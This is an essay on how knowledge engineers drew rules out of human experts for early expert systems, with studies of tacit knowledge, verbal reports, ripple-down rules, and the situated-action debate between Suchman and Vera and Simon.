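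If the specialist has compiled a rule she once knew, the engineer could recover it by reading the manual she trained from, or by having an apprentice who still works step by step think aloud. He could also give her a pump of an unfamiliar design, which might force her to reason slowly enough to report the steps. None of these methods would show that she still uses the rule on ordinary pumps.

### The Dreyfus stages

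The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who worked in operations research, thought experts no longer use such rules. They first set out their theory in a report for the US Air Force, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980). Their later essay *From Socrates to Expert Systems* illustrates the stages with driving and chess.

| Stage | How the person decides | Example from driving |
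|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies rules to features that anyone can recognize | Shifts to second gear at ten miles an hour |
| Advanced beginner | Also uses signs learned from examples | Shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | Chooses a plan, which determines what to pay attention to | Works out whether he is taking an exit ramp too fast, then what to do |
| Proficient | Sees what needs to be done but has to decide how | Feels that he is going too fast, then decides whether to brake |
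| Expert | Sees what to do and does it | Slows down |

A chess player similarly begins by counting the value of the pieces and ends by seeing the best move. In the Dreyfuses' view, people reach the last two stages through experience rather than by learning better rules. They gradually learn to distinguish more situations and to respond to each, until the expert "is simply not following any rules". An engineer who asks for rules therefore makes the expert recall the ones she learned as a beginner. Her "vibration and heat" could be an example. The Dreyfuses also cite Feigenbaum's complaint that experts would agree with a rule he suggested, then say that it wasn't true once you had seen enough cases. He feared that their knowledge would turn into "ten thousand special cases", which is exactly what the Dreyfuses thought it was.

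Stuart Dreyfus tested the role of calculation by having Julio Kaplan, an international master, play chess at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that a strong player can choose good moves with little deliberate analysis. But rules that had become automatic through practice would not need his attention either, so the experiment can't show whether he was using any. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), the Dreyfuses conceded that the theory of unconscious rules was "not provably mistaken", though they found it very implausible. They thought that practice changes the brain in ways that nobody can describe as rules, and they pointed out that artificial neural networks can learn from examples without being given a theory of the subject.

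The Dreyfuses' argument about beginners' rules is a useful warning about asking experts general questions, but it does not cover everything experts say. The experts who corrected R1's computer orders supplied hundreds of rules for special situations, which a beginner is unlikely to learn first. The Dreyfuses also predicted that programs built from rules and facts would never be better than competent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, mostly by searching enormous numbers of moves. Its win disproved the prediction for chess, but it is not evidence that grandmasters think the same way.

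### Intuition as recognition

Simon accepted that experts often see the answer immediately, but explained this as recognition of patterns stored in memory. In 1973, he and William Chase showed that a chess master can look at a position from a game for a few seconds and then put most of the pieces back from memory, whereas a beginner can put back only a few. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. Masters therefore seemed to recognize familiar groups of pieces, each of which could bring to mind a plan or a move.

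The Dreyfuses themselves cite an estimate that a master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position. Nobody could recite that many, and a player may also be unable to say what distinguishes one pattern from another. But a program can store the patterns and link them to moves. Researchers have built programs that learn patterns from chess positions and reproduce much of what players of different strengths remember. So an expert's inability to state her knowledge doesn't show that a program can't contain it.

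Whether a chess master's pattern recognition counts as following rules depends partly on how we define a rule. "If you see this pattern, consider this move" is an if-then rule, so Simon could say that the master has tens of thousands of small ones. The Dreyfuses objected that this leaves the hard part unexplained, namely what makes a new position similar to an old one and what to do when several similar positions suggest different moves. An engineer would need to answer these questions, but could look for answers by testing different measures of similarity against the expert's decisions.

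Gobet and Chassy (2009), in *Expertise and intuition*, conclude that both theories have empirical weaknesses. They favor a theory in which some familiar patterns grow into larger templates, with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. They argue that this explains how a player who recognizes a position from its parts can still take it in as a whole, which the Dreyfuses thought was impossible.

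The two sides also disagreed about how much experts calculate. Fernand Gobet wrote that the Dreyfuses denied that experts search through possible moves. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) called this baseless and quoted an earlier passage about a master who "puts calculation in the service of intuition". Gobet's reading is understandable, since the Dreyfuses' essay says that an expert normally "does not even think", but it also says that the best experts think before they act when they have time. If so, an expert who thinks aloud may report the moves she considers, even though she can't report how each one came to mind.

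### The laser builders

Scientists can also fail to pass on their knowledge even when they have plenty of space to write it down. In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian laboratory had announced the design the year before. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. But in *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone. The laboratories learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or by taking on someone who had worked there. Even then they often failed at first and had to go back for more help.

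Some of the missing information was withheld rather than tacit. One scientist admitted that he told visitors the truth but not the whole truth. In other cases, the people who had a working laser were mistaken about what mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. Yet a third laboratory had a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory had one with electrodes made from lengths of aluminum banister rail.

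Collins described a further problem in a 2021 interview with Physics Today. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but this made the lead to the top electrode too long, giving it too much inductance for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode and copied it. For a time, people built working lasers without knowing that the lead's length mattered, but once they understood this, anyone could explain it in a sentence.

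In 1974 Collins made the stronger claim that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules "which may be impossible to formulate in principle". His example of the length of a lead is no evidence for this. The letter *x* in algebra is a better example. A student has to know when two *x*'s mean the same thing, and any list of rules for this ends up looking like a list of all the ways people have used the letter. But this shows only that such a list is hard to finish, not that finishing it is impossible.

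In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins distinguished several reasons why personal contact helps. People may conceal things, or need to point at something that words don't convey. They may do something important without realizing it, or have abilities, such as speaking their own language grammatically, that nobody yet knows how to explain. One person may also not realize what the other needs to be told, while the other doesn't know what to ask. That fits the specialist who did not mention the fresh grease. Collins says two scientists can solve this problem by watching each other work, so the engineer might learn more by attempting a diagnosis while the specialist watches.

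### The sugar factory

It is hard to test whether a pump specialist or a laser builder has learned a rule without knowing it, because nobody is sure what the rule is. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, avoided this difficulty by using simulated systems with rules they had written themselves. In one, people ran a sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ. The factory followed this equation:

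Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

Pₜ is the new output in thousands of tons, Wₜ is the new number of workers in hundreds, and Pₜ₋₁ is the previous output. The output can't go below 1 or above 12. On about two-thirds of turns, the computer also moves the output one step up or down at random.

Suppose the factory is producing 6,000 tons and the target is 9,000. Without the random changes, a few turns might go like this:

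1. The manager hires 900 workers. Output is 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons.
2. She keeps the 900 workers. Output is 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, or 6,000 tons.
3. She reduces the number to 800. Output is 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, or 10,000 tons, which is close enough to count as a success.

The same number of workers can therefore produce very different amounts of sugar. The best method is to choose a number halfway between the current output and the target, but people seldom realize this right away.

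Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at controlling computer-simulated systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Explaining a system to people improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also had to talk while working. Talking without the explanation made no difference. People who controlled the systems better tended to answer fewer questions correctly, which some researchers took as evidence of two competing ways of learning, one of them unconscious.

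Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, proposed a simpler explanation for that last result. Participants typically had to predict the factory's next output from its current output and the next number of workers. Someone who quickly reaches the target and stays there sees only a few combinations of output and workers. A worse manager sees more of them, and so may remember more of the answers.

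Their experiment with 38 students supported this. In the second of two blocks of 30 turns, students who were on target more often tended to have seen fewer different combinations (a correlation of −.40), and those who had seen more combinations tended to answer more questions correctly (.37). Students correctly answered 56 percent of the questions about combinations they had seen and 39 percent of the others. They may have been remembering particular turns rather than using a general rule, conscious or unconscious.

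A second experiment showed the limits of this explanation. Students whose target kept changing saw more combinations than those with a fixed target, but they answered fewer questions correctly. Buchner and colleagues suggest that these students saw too many combinations to remember. They also say their argument applies only to the negative correlations, so it does not account for the separate effects of practice and explanation.

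David Shanks and Mark St. John made a more general criticism in 1994, arguing that a test of what people know should ask for the information that guides their performance. Buchner and colleagues show how a test can fail to do this. Five of their students said that the way to make 9,000 tons was to keep about 900 workers. When the researchers simulated managers who always did this, the managers were on target for an average of 10.3 turns out of 30. The students averaged 7.6 in the first block and about 9 in the second. So a student could do fairly well by following a rule that he could easily state but that would not help him answer questions about the factory.

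This weakens the case that good managers had learned the factory's equation unconsciously, but it does not show that they could have described everything they did. Some may have relied on a feeling that a certain number of workers was right. An engineer questioning a specialist should therefore ask how she would respond to a problem as well as how the machine behaves. A specialist who can't predict how a pump's temperature will change may still be able to say what she would do about a hot one.

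### What the engineer should try

The engineer will rarely know in advance why the specialist can't explain how she tells one rattle from another. He could start by asking an apprentice what to listen for, in case the specialist learned the same rule and has stopped paying attention to it. He should then test the rule on pumps she has already diagnosed. If it gives wrong answers, it may be a beginner's rule that she has outgrown.

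If better questions don't produce a rule, he could record several hundred pumps, have her sort the recordings, and look for what distinguishes the groups, by himself or with an algorithm that derives rules from classified cases. He might find that she calls a rattle serious when it gets louder as the inlet valve closes. She might never have noticed this, but she could confirm it at once by listening again. The program could use such a rule whether or not she does.

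If he still finds no rule, he could store the recordings with her diagnoses and have the program compare each new pump's recording with the most similar stored ones, or he could train a neural network on them. Neither method uses rules a person can read, so the program's mistakes are harder to correct. He can choose either without deciding whether the Dreyfuses were right that there is no rule. A failed search can't settle that, because the difference may lie in something the recordings left out, such as the vibration she feels through the floor.

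## Describing, explaining and justifying in knowledge elicitation interviews

Having a specialist sort hundreds of recordings is slow, and most knowledge engineers interviewed their experts instead. Their questions determined what they could learn. An engineer might ask the pump specialist what she is thinking now, how she decided a particular case, how she diagnoses a fault in general, or why a diagnosis is right. She could answer all four questions with "the housing is hot", but the answer would be evidence of something different each time.

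| Question | What it calls for | Where the answer can come from |
|---|---|---|
| "What are you thinking now?" | A description of her present thoughts | Short-term memory |
| "How did you decide that case?" | An explanation of one past decision | Her memory of the case, or a guess about what usually leads to such a decision |
| "How do you diagnose this in general?" | A rule or method | Cases she remembers, her training, or what she would teach an apprentice |
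| "Why is that right?" | A justification of the conclusion | Anything she knows about pumps, whether or not she thought of it at the time |

Nisbett and Wilson disagreed with Ericsson and Simon mainly about explanations of particular decisions. Neither side gives an engineer much reason to treat an expert's account of a general method, or a justification, as a record of the expert's thinking. If the engineer asks why a diagnosis is right, a specialist can correctly answer that a worn bearing creates friction and friction creates heat, without describing how she reached the diagnosis. The engineer would be wrong to conclude from this answer that she reasoned from friction.

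Yet these were the questions engineers usually asked. Vlaanderen (1990), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, repeats advice from *Building Expert Systems*, a standard 1983 handbook that listed 21 questions for the engineer to answer early in a project. They include "What is given and what is inferred?" and "Do the strategies have names?" None of the 21 is about a particular case. The handbook did recommend testing a prototype on difficult examples later, but an engineer who shows an expert a wrong diagnosis and asks what is wrong with it is still asking for a justification.

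Another of the handbook's 21 questions is whether the engineer can separate the knowledge needed to solve a problem from the knowledge used to justify the solution, which implies that the two can differ. But an engineer who has asked only general questions cannot separate them, because an expert can state both kinds of knowledge in exactly the same form.

### Warnings from psychologists

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already found that experts say little about their methods while they work. *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (Bainbridge, 1974) describes people controlling the electricity supply to five steel furnaces. They had to use as much power as they could without exceeding a fixed allowance for each half hour. They made only nine or ten adjustments an hour, too few to reveal how they decided, so Bainbridge had them think aloud while running a simulation.

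Bainbridge sorted the phrases by content, such as the present rate of power use or the next stage of a furnace, and found that about a dozen routines accounted for most of them. But people said hardly anything about their strategy, so she had to work it out by trial and error, looking for the smallest set of conditions that would explain why one routine followed another.

In the strategy she arrived at, when power use was acceptable, the operator reviewed the furnaces and predicted which change would matter next. If it was not, he first checked whether a furnace was about to change stage in a way that would correct the problem. He chose a furnace to adjust only if none was.

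This also explained some odd mistakes. An operator might predict that he would need to adjust the power when a certain furnace changed stage. If another furnace changed first and made the adjustment unnecessary, he might make it anyway because he hadn't updated his prediction. Bainbridge thought that protocols could be the only way to explain such actions. An operator asked how he controlled the furnaces in general would be unlikely to mention acting on an outdated prediction, since he wouldn't recommend doing so.

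Her reconstruction assumes, as she states openly, that speech reflects the underlying thoughts without distorting them. A different set of conditions might also have fitted the same sequence of phrases. In a 1979 paper on process operators, she compared interviews, questionnaires and protocols as sources of evidence, and warned that what people say about their thinking may not match it. She still considered verbal reports useful, as long as the investigator chose the method to suit the kind of knowledge wanted.

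In 1987 the experimental psychologist Robert Hoffman criticized unstructured interviews on more practical grounds, because they produced few informative statements per minute compared with other methods. He recommended giving experts special tasks, such as solving a familiar problem with some of the usual information missing or working on an unusually difficult case. Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues later described such contrived tasks, in *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, as a way to reveal reasoning without necessarily asking about it. If the engineer withholds the temperature and the specialist can still diagnose the pump, the engineer has learned something about how she uses temperature without her having to put it into words.

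The psychologist Jonathan Evans argued in 1988 that much of experts' knowledge of how to do things is tacit, and that they cannot consciously report it in interviews. He wanted engineers to choose psychological methods to suit the type of knowledge they sought. Ian Neale's review *First generation expert systems* (1988) similarly concludes that no method is best for everything, and that system builders often tended to overvalue textbooks and experts' claims about how they solve problems.

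Engineers had reasons to avoid think-aloud reports. In *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues compared protocol analysis, which uses these reports, with structured interviews and two methods in which experts organize concepts by sorting cards or building a hierarchy. In tests with eight experts in each of two fields, protocol analysis was the least efficient method despite its popularity. This is a serious objection for an engineer with a deadline. But efficiency here means how much knowledge a method yields for the effort, so the result doesn't show how accurately experts describe their thinking.

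One compromise was to begin with description. Wood and Ford (1993), in *Structuring Interviews with Experts During Knowledge Elicitation*, proposed a four-phase interview that started by identifying the important things and concepts in the expert's field. They also wanted to keep the interview separate from the programming, partly to stop engineers from oversimplifying complex ideas. An engineer who needs if-then rules quickly may read them into an expert's descriptions. But learning the expert's vocabulary still doesn't tell the engineer which concepts affected a particular diagnosis.

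### Why experts' rules kept needing exceptions

In *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition* (1990), Paul Compton and Bob Jansen argued that experts justify their conclusions rather than report how they reached them, and that the justification depends on the context in which someone asks for it. They thought this was a more fundamental problem than poorly chosen questions.

Suppose an apprentice thinks a vibrating pump is short of water, and a specialist tells him the bearing is worn. When he asks why, she says the pump isn't rattling. If he had thought the pump was loose on its base, she would have said the bearing housing was hot. Each answer is good because it rules out the alternative he had in mind. But either would make a bad rule if an engineer turned it into one. Many healthy pumps don't rattle, for example.

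Compton and Jansen based their argument on GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid hormone tests for a hospital laboratory in Sydney. When it came into routine use in the mid-1980s, experts accepted about 96 percent of its interpretations. After four years of corrections they accepted 99.7 percent, but the builders had roughly doubled the knowledge base to deal with those last few percent of cases. Individual rules also grew, as the builders added conditions to stop them from applying where they shouldn't.

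The growth alone is weak evidence about how experts explain themselves. Rare cases would need extra rules even if experts described their thinking perfectly, and R1 also grew greatly after its builders thought they had covered the basic task. The correction process fits Compton and Jansen's argument better. An expert could readily say why one interpretation was wrong, but changing a rule to match could spoil interpretations that had been right. Like the MYCIN group, the builders reran old cases after each change and adjusted the rule until those cases came out correctly again. The expert's reason was adequate for the case in front of her but not for all the other cases to which the program applied it.

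Compton and Jansen's remedy was to keep the reason in its context. They called the method ripple-down rules. Each rule can have exceptions, the exceptions can have exceptions of their own, and the program stores every rule with the case that prompted it. A correction works like this:

1. The program gives a conclusion about a new case, and the expert rejects it and supplies the right one.
2. The program finds the rule that produced the wrong conclusion and shows her the case stored with that rule next to the new case.
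3. She chooses one or more differences between the two cases that justify the new conclusion.
4. The program makes these differences the conditions of a new rule and attaches it as an exception to the old one. It stores the new case with the new rule and leaves the old rule as it was.

If the engineer had used this method with the pump specialist, he might have ended up with these rules:

| Rule | When the program tries it | Condition | Conclusion | Stored case |
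|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For every pump | Vibration and a hot housing | Worn bearing | Pump 1 |
| 2 | Only if rule 1 applies | Rattling | Blocked inlet | Pump 13 |
| 3 | Only if rule 2 applies | Loose guard | Worn bearing | Pump 40 |

The program first diagnoses a worn bearing in pump 13. When the specialist rejects this, the program shows her pump 1, which was also hot and vibrating but did not rattle. She picks the rattle as the difference, and it becomes the condition for rule 2, which diagnoses a blocked inlet. Pump 40 also rattles, but only because its guard is loose, so she adds an exception to rule 2. The program always uses the last rule that applies, so it diagnoses a worn bearing in pump 40 and still diagnoses a blocked inlet in pump 13.

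The new rule can't change the diagnosis of the stored case, because that case lacks the feature she picked. It also can't affect pumps that never reach it. If a pump rattles but its housing is cool, rule 1 doesn't apply and the program never tries rule 2. This keeps the program from applying her remark too widely, but she may have to make the same remark again in another part of the structure.

The method requires much less of an expert than an interview does. She only has to name a relevant difference between two cases she can see, and doesn't have to remember how she reached her diagnosis. She gives her answer as a justification, and the program uses it as one. A pathologist, rather than a knowledge engineer, later added roughly 2,000 rules in this way to PEIRS, a system that interpreted chemical pathology reports at a Sydney hospital.

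Still, the expert can choose badly. If she had picked the fresh grease on pump 13, the program would have diagnosed a blocked inlet in the next hot, vibrating pump that somebody had just greased. She also can't correct a wrong diagnosis until somebody notices it. And if the engineer's records don't include sound, the program can't show her that one pump rattled and the other didn't.

### Rules without reasons

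A rule can give the right answer without including the reason it is right. William Clancey, who worked on using MYCIN's rules to teach students, analyzed several of them in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One rule prevented the program from recommending the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The rule included the age and the drug but not the reason, which is that tetracycline binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolor the teeth.

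Any physician could have explained why children under eight should not be given tetracycline, but MYCIN did not need the reason to choose a drug. The program explained its recommendations by displaying the rules it had used, so a student who asked why a six-year-old could not have tetracycline would learn only that the child was under eight.

Another of Clancey's examples was a meningitis rule that named the bacteria to suspect if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition came first so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic, but a student could easily mistake 17 for a medical threshold. The rule's author had put common sense about interviewing patients into the order of the conditions, where the program could use it but couldn't explain it. Clancey's later diagnostic program represented that kind of strategy separately.

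The tetracycline rule lacks a fact about the drug, and the obvious way to get it is to ask "Why is that right?" Engineers should therefore ask experts for justifications, even though these are poor evidence of how experts think. The meningitis rule lacks an account of how a physician decides what to ask next. To get that, an engineer would do better to watch and record consultations, as Bainbridge did with her operators.

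### When a correct rule is enough

Many builders would have replied that none of this mattered as long as the rules were correct. An expert system is meant to diagnose the pump, and the specialist's thinking is only one possible source of rules. MYCIN's designers had not set out to simulate human reasoning, and Slatter, in *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design*, reports that the same was largely true of most well-known systems, including R1.

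He argues against copying an expert too closely because experts forget things, handle probabilities badly and disagree with their colleagues, and a faithful copy would do the same. He adds that a builder may want to combine the knowledge of several specialists, and nobody can meaningfully average the ways they think. On this view, an expert's invented reason is as good as a true memory if the resulting rule works.

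Builders can also test whether elicited knowledge works without knowing where it came from. Duncan and Praetorius (1987) extracted diagnostic rules from what process operators said, though they expected some distortion because the operators had to put their knowledge into words and say things one at a time. They judged how much knowledge they had captured partly by using the rules in training. If trainees diagnose faults well with the rules, the rules are useful whether or not any experienced operator follows them.

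The defense is sound when the cases are routine and somebody can check the answers independently, for instance by taking the pump apart. It is weaker when the only check is another expert's opinion, which Slatter says is often the case. A program whose answers match its expert's may repeat her mistakes, so the match does not establish that its rules are correct.

Even a good check can miss a rule's failures on unusual cases, because the test may not include any. If a rule fails on one pump in 200, a random test of 150 pumps, the number of cases used to test PUFF, has about a 47 percent chance (.995 to the power of 150) of including none of the failures. The engineer would then reasonably call the rule correct. Even a perfectly accurate account of how the specialist diagnosed those 150 pumps might not reveal the exception, since she might not have needed to think about it.

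Knowing why the rule holds would help. A physician who knows that tetracycline stains teeth can see that the drug is still worth giving to a child who might otherwise die of an infection that no other available drug can treat. MYCIN's rule excluded the drug based on age alone. So the defense is right that a builder doesn't need an account of the expert's mind, but wrong if it means that he needs only the rule.

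Explanation creates a second difficulty. Slatter notes that physicians did not adopt MYCIN for daily use despite its technical success, and he expects people to accept a program more readily if they can understand its reasoning. That is plausible, but MYCIN is weak evidence for it, since physicians also had to find time to type answers to the program's questions. A user deciding whether to trust a diagnosis mainly needs a good reason for it, and a justification that played no part in the expert's own reasoning can provide one. But a student who wants to learn how the specialist works needs to know what the specialist actually does. If the program presents the specialist's justifications as her method, the student will learn something false even when every diagnosis is right.

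The lack of recorded reasons is clearest when someone has to maintain the program. Suppose the pump program contains a rule to ignore a hot housing on the day somebody greases the bearing. Two years later the factory switches to a grease that doesn't make a healthy bearing run hot. The old rule now hides real faults, but an engineer who reads it can't connect it with the change of grease. If an earlier engineer had asked the specialist why the rule was right, and written down that the old grease made healthy bearings run hot for hours, the current engineer would know which rule to remove.

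## Expert accounts as products of a situation and an audience

An engineer may record a specialist's explanation of why fresh grease makes a healthy bearing run hot, but not learn how she knew the bearing had been greased. She might have noticed a clean smear around the fitting, or passed a mechanic with a grease gun on her way in. If he interviews her in an office, she may not mention the smear because it isn't there to remind her.

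In the 1980s and early 1990s, two anthropologists who worked among computer scientists argued that engineers misunderstood omissions like this one. The engineers treated an expert's account as a report of rules in her head, with some errors and gaps. In the anthropologists' view, the expert puts the account together for a particular listener, and her skill depends partly on surroundings that the account leaves out. An engineer who turns the account into a program is therefore using it for a purpose it was never meant to serve.

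### Plans before and after action

Lucy Suchman developed the argument at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto in *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a thesis that she published as a book in 1987. It begins by comparing two navigators, an example she took from earlier anthropologists. The European navigator charts a course, works to stay on it, and can describe it because he has the chart. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off toward an island and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point toward the island at any moment, but he can't describe his course. Suchman thought that even the European really steers as the Trukese navigator does, by responding to conditions as they arise.

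She argued that people use plans to think and talk about an action before or after they perform it. The common view in artificial intelligence at the time was that people act by forming a plan and carrying it out. In her account, people keep a plan vague beforehand because they can't foresee the circumstances. Afterwards, they describe what they did as if it had followed the plan, and leave out the improvising. Plans, she wrote, "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". She made a similar point with an example from the philosopher John Searle. A man can use a shopping list to know what to bring home, and later to explain what he bought, but the list doesn't describe how he found the bacon or chose between brands.

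Suchman doubted that an engineer could ever fill in everything that was missing by asking more questions. She cited an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had his students write down a short conversation, with what people said on the left of the page and what they understood on the right. The more precision Garfinkel demanded, the longer the task became. When he told them to assume that he would know only what they literally wrote, they gave up. In Suchman's view, each explanation created more to explain, so the students were not simply copying out a long list that already existed.

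She also used an example from Hubert Dreyfus. A man who dashes out of his office will say, if someone stops him, that he believed the floor continued on the other side of the door. But he probably had no such thought as he ran. He came up with the belief when someone asked him to explain what he did. A specialist questioned about her assumptions could likewise list many true things that she never thought about at the pump.

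Garfinkel's exercise shows that every account leaves something for the listener to fill in. An engineer doesn't need a complete account, though, and Garfinkel's students had presumably understood their conversations well enough without writing anything down.

### The photocopier

Suchman tested the idea that people act by following plans, using a machine whose designers had relied on that idea. Xerox researchers had attached a computer to a large photocopier to act as an expert in its use. The program asked people what kind of copies they wanted, chose a plan for the job, and displayed the instructions one step at a time. It had no camera or microphone, and moved to the next step when sensors registered a change, such as a closed cover or a document in the tray.

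She filmed people using the machine for the first time, some of them in pairs, on tasks she knew gave beginners trouble. She transcribed the tapes in four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, what they did that it could detect, what it did in response, and the designers' reason for that response.

The design worked well when people did what the designers had expected. When one pair decided to redo a copy at a smaller size, the program skipped the instructions for placing the document and closing the cover, which they had already followed. It kept no record of their first attempt and skipped those steps only because the cover was still closed.

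Another pair wanted four copies of a document with several loose pages. The instructions stated that all the pages should go in the tray together, but they don't seem to have read that part. They put in only the first page and pressed start, and the machine made four copies of it. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked. She looked at the display, which showed that the copies were finished, and took this as a yes. She removed the first page, held the second over the tray, asked, "Does it say to put it in yet?" and then put it in.

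The program's next step was for her to clear the tray, so the display again showed an instruction to remove the original. She answered that she had moved the original and put in the second page. She then waited for the machine to copy page two, but the program could not continue until the tray was empty.

The sensors had correctly registered a document in the tray, but they could not distinguish a single page from a complete document. The program also had no way to register her question, although a person standing beside her would have known from it exactly what had gone wrong. Her actions matched the designers' plan for a while, even though she was following a different one. The engineer has a similar problem when his program's diagnoses match the specialist's on the first dozen pumps.

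Suchman chose to study beginners because their difficulties expose work that practiced users do without anyone noticing. The tapes are therefore good evidence that a stored plan is a poor substitute for seeing what somebody is doing, but much weaker evidence about how experts think.

Suchman had ruled out interviews because people asked about their actions leave out the passing circumstances she wanted to study. Yet she called the users' speech her richest source of information. Two people working together have to tell each other what they think is happening, so they produce a protocol without being asked. Ericsson and Simon would have classed much of this as social speech rather than thinking aloud. Suchman recognized that collaborating could itself organize what the pairs did, though she set this aside in her analysis. So even her evidence consisted partly of accounts produced for an audience,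 and she had good reason to trust them because she could compare them with the events on the tape.

### Fieldwork among the builders

Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist, worked inside laboratories that built expert systems, including one at Stanford. She watched knowledge engineers and talked with them about their work. They spoke of knowledge as something in an expert's head that they had to extract and transfer to a machine. They usually tried to extract it by interviewing a single expert, and seldom watched that person at work.

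Forsythe (1993), in *The construction of work in artificial intelligence*, connects this habit with how the engineers thought about their own work. They counted designing and programming systems as work, but tended to leave out much of what filled their days, such as meetings and messages to colleagues. Forsythe argues that they were selective in the same way when they studied experts. An engineer who doesn't think of chatting with the night shift as part of a pump specialist's job won't ask her about it, and if she sees her job the same way, she won't mention it, even though the night shift told her about the grease.

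Forsythe blamed these deletions for the failure of expert systems in real settings, because they left the programs with only part of what the experts knew. This is plausible, but fieldwork can't separate it from other causes, such as the typing that MYCIN required of physicians. And some systems, such as R1, drew on several experts rather than one.

Roy offers another explanation in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay for an MIT course. He objects that Forsythe focused too narrowly on the engineers, and points out that any notation for knowledge commits its users to a theory of reasoning and a view of what exists, and so biases what they can encode. If he is right, an engineer could watch a specialist for a month and still lose much of what they saw when writing it as if-then rules.

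Forsythe and Bruce Buchanan, one of the leaders of the MYCIN project, also wrote a paper of advice for the engineers. *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1989) describes pitfalls in the engineers' interviewing technique and in their conceptual approach. Training could probably stop an engineer from interrupting the specialist or suggesting answers to her. But even if he became an excellent interviewer, he might never visit the pump room if he still believed that she had a fixed stock of knowledge waiting for him to collect.

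### Testing the argument

Put together, the anthropologists' case has roughly four steps:

1. When an expert explains her work, she shapes the explanation for a listener and a purpose.
2. Skilled work depends on surroundings that an expert can use without describing them.
3. An explanation given away from the work therefore leaves out part of what makes the work succeed.
4. The expert has no inner rules that a better explanation could reveal, because rules and plans are ways of talking about action and do not produce it.

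Compton and Jansen's experience with thyroid reports supports the claim that experts shape what they say for a listener in interviews. It is less clear that they do so when thinking aloud. An explanation can also suit its audience and still be true. The specialist may tell an apprentice "vibration and heat" because he is a beginner, but she may also use vibration and heat herself.

How much experts depend on their surroundings varies with the job. PUFF interpreted measurements of patients' breathing, which a physiologist could read at a desk. It agreed closely with its expert, which suggests that interviews away from the patients left out little of importance. A pump specialist walks around the machine and can hear it, touch it and ask who was there last, so an interview away from the machine could leave out far more.

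The engineer can often recover what she leaves out. Once he learns about the grease, he can have the program ask about it, and once he learns about the rattle, he can install a microphone. Similarly, the British laser builders could explain the short lead once they understood it. So the third step is a reason to be cautious about accounts that nobody has checked against the work, but it doesn't show that they must fail.

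None of this implies that there are no inner rules. An expert could have thousands of rules, apply them to what she sees around her, and describe them badly when a stranger asks.

### Vera and Simon's reply

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, who had himself defended verbal reports, took roughly that position in *Situated Action* (1993). They argued that a model of thinking based on symbols can include a person's dealings with her surroundings. They used "symbol" to mean any internal pattern that stands for something, such as an object or a movement. The pattern need not be a word, and the person need not be aware of it.

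Their example is a driver who seems simply to follow a bend in the road. In their model, her visual system turns a complicated image into a symbol for a left-hand curve. A rule, "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left", then produces a symbol for the action, which her motor system turns into arm movements. The rule depends on the road at every moment. She notices almost none of this process, but that doesn't show that she has no rule.

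Vera and Simon also disputed Suchman's conclusions about plans. In her 1987 book, she describes someone who plans a canoe route down a set of rapids, then effectively abandons the plan in the water and falls back on skill. Vera and Simon replied that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out. They argued that most plans are strategies for choosing each action in light of what has just happened. An expert canoeist, for example, steers around an unexpected rock, then returns to the planned route.

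They conceded in a footnote that Suchman, on the same page, allows that the plan may determine where the canoeist starts from. Both sides agreed that the plan affects how the canoe enters the rapids, and neither thought that it specifies every stroke. They disagreed about whether it still guides the canoeist further down. Researchers could investigate this by having canoeists draw their routes beforehand, then filming them to see whether they return to those routes after a detour.

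Suchman replied in the same issue of the journal with *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). Her thesis treats planning as part of practical activity and asks how people use a plan once they are acting. That is a fair correction to anyone who thought she meant that people act without plans or that plans are useless. But she had also written that plans are not the mechanism that generates action, and Vera and Simon were entitled to challenge that. If a canoeist goes back to the left bank because she decided to beforehand, her plan is one of the causes of her action.

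William Clancey, who had analyzed MYCIN's rules a decade earlier, raised a harder problem for Vera and Simon. In a reply also called *Situated Action*, Clancey (1993) rejected the assumption that processes in the brain are the same kind of thing as the symbols people write. The rule about the curving road is a description by two psychologists, and it could fit what drivers do even if nothing in a driver's head resembles it. Vera and Simon partly concede this when they say that such rules imply nothing about how neurons operate. But they also allow the activation of a neuron to count as a symbol, and with so broad a definition it is hard to imagine a finding about the brain that would count against their view. The programs they cite do show that rules can reproduce much skilled behavior, which is what an engineer needs.

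### Watching the work

The engineer can watch the specialist at work without first deciding whether she has inner rules. Vera and Simon themselves called the study of people using tools in context complementary to their own approach. Their theory also gives the engineer a reason to watch her, because if her rules operate without her awareness, she can't recite them in an office.

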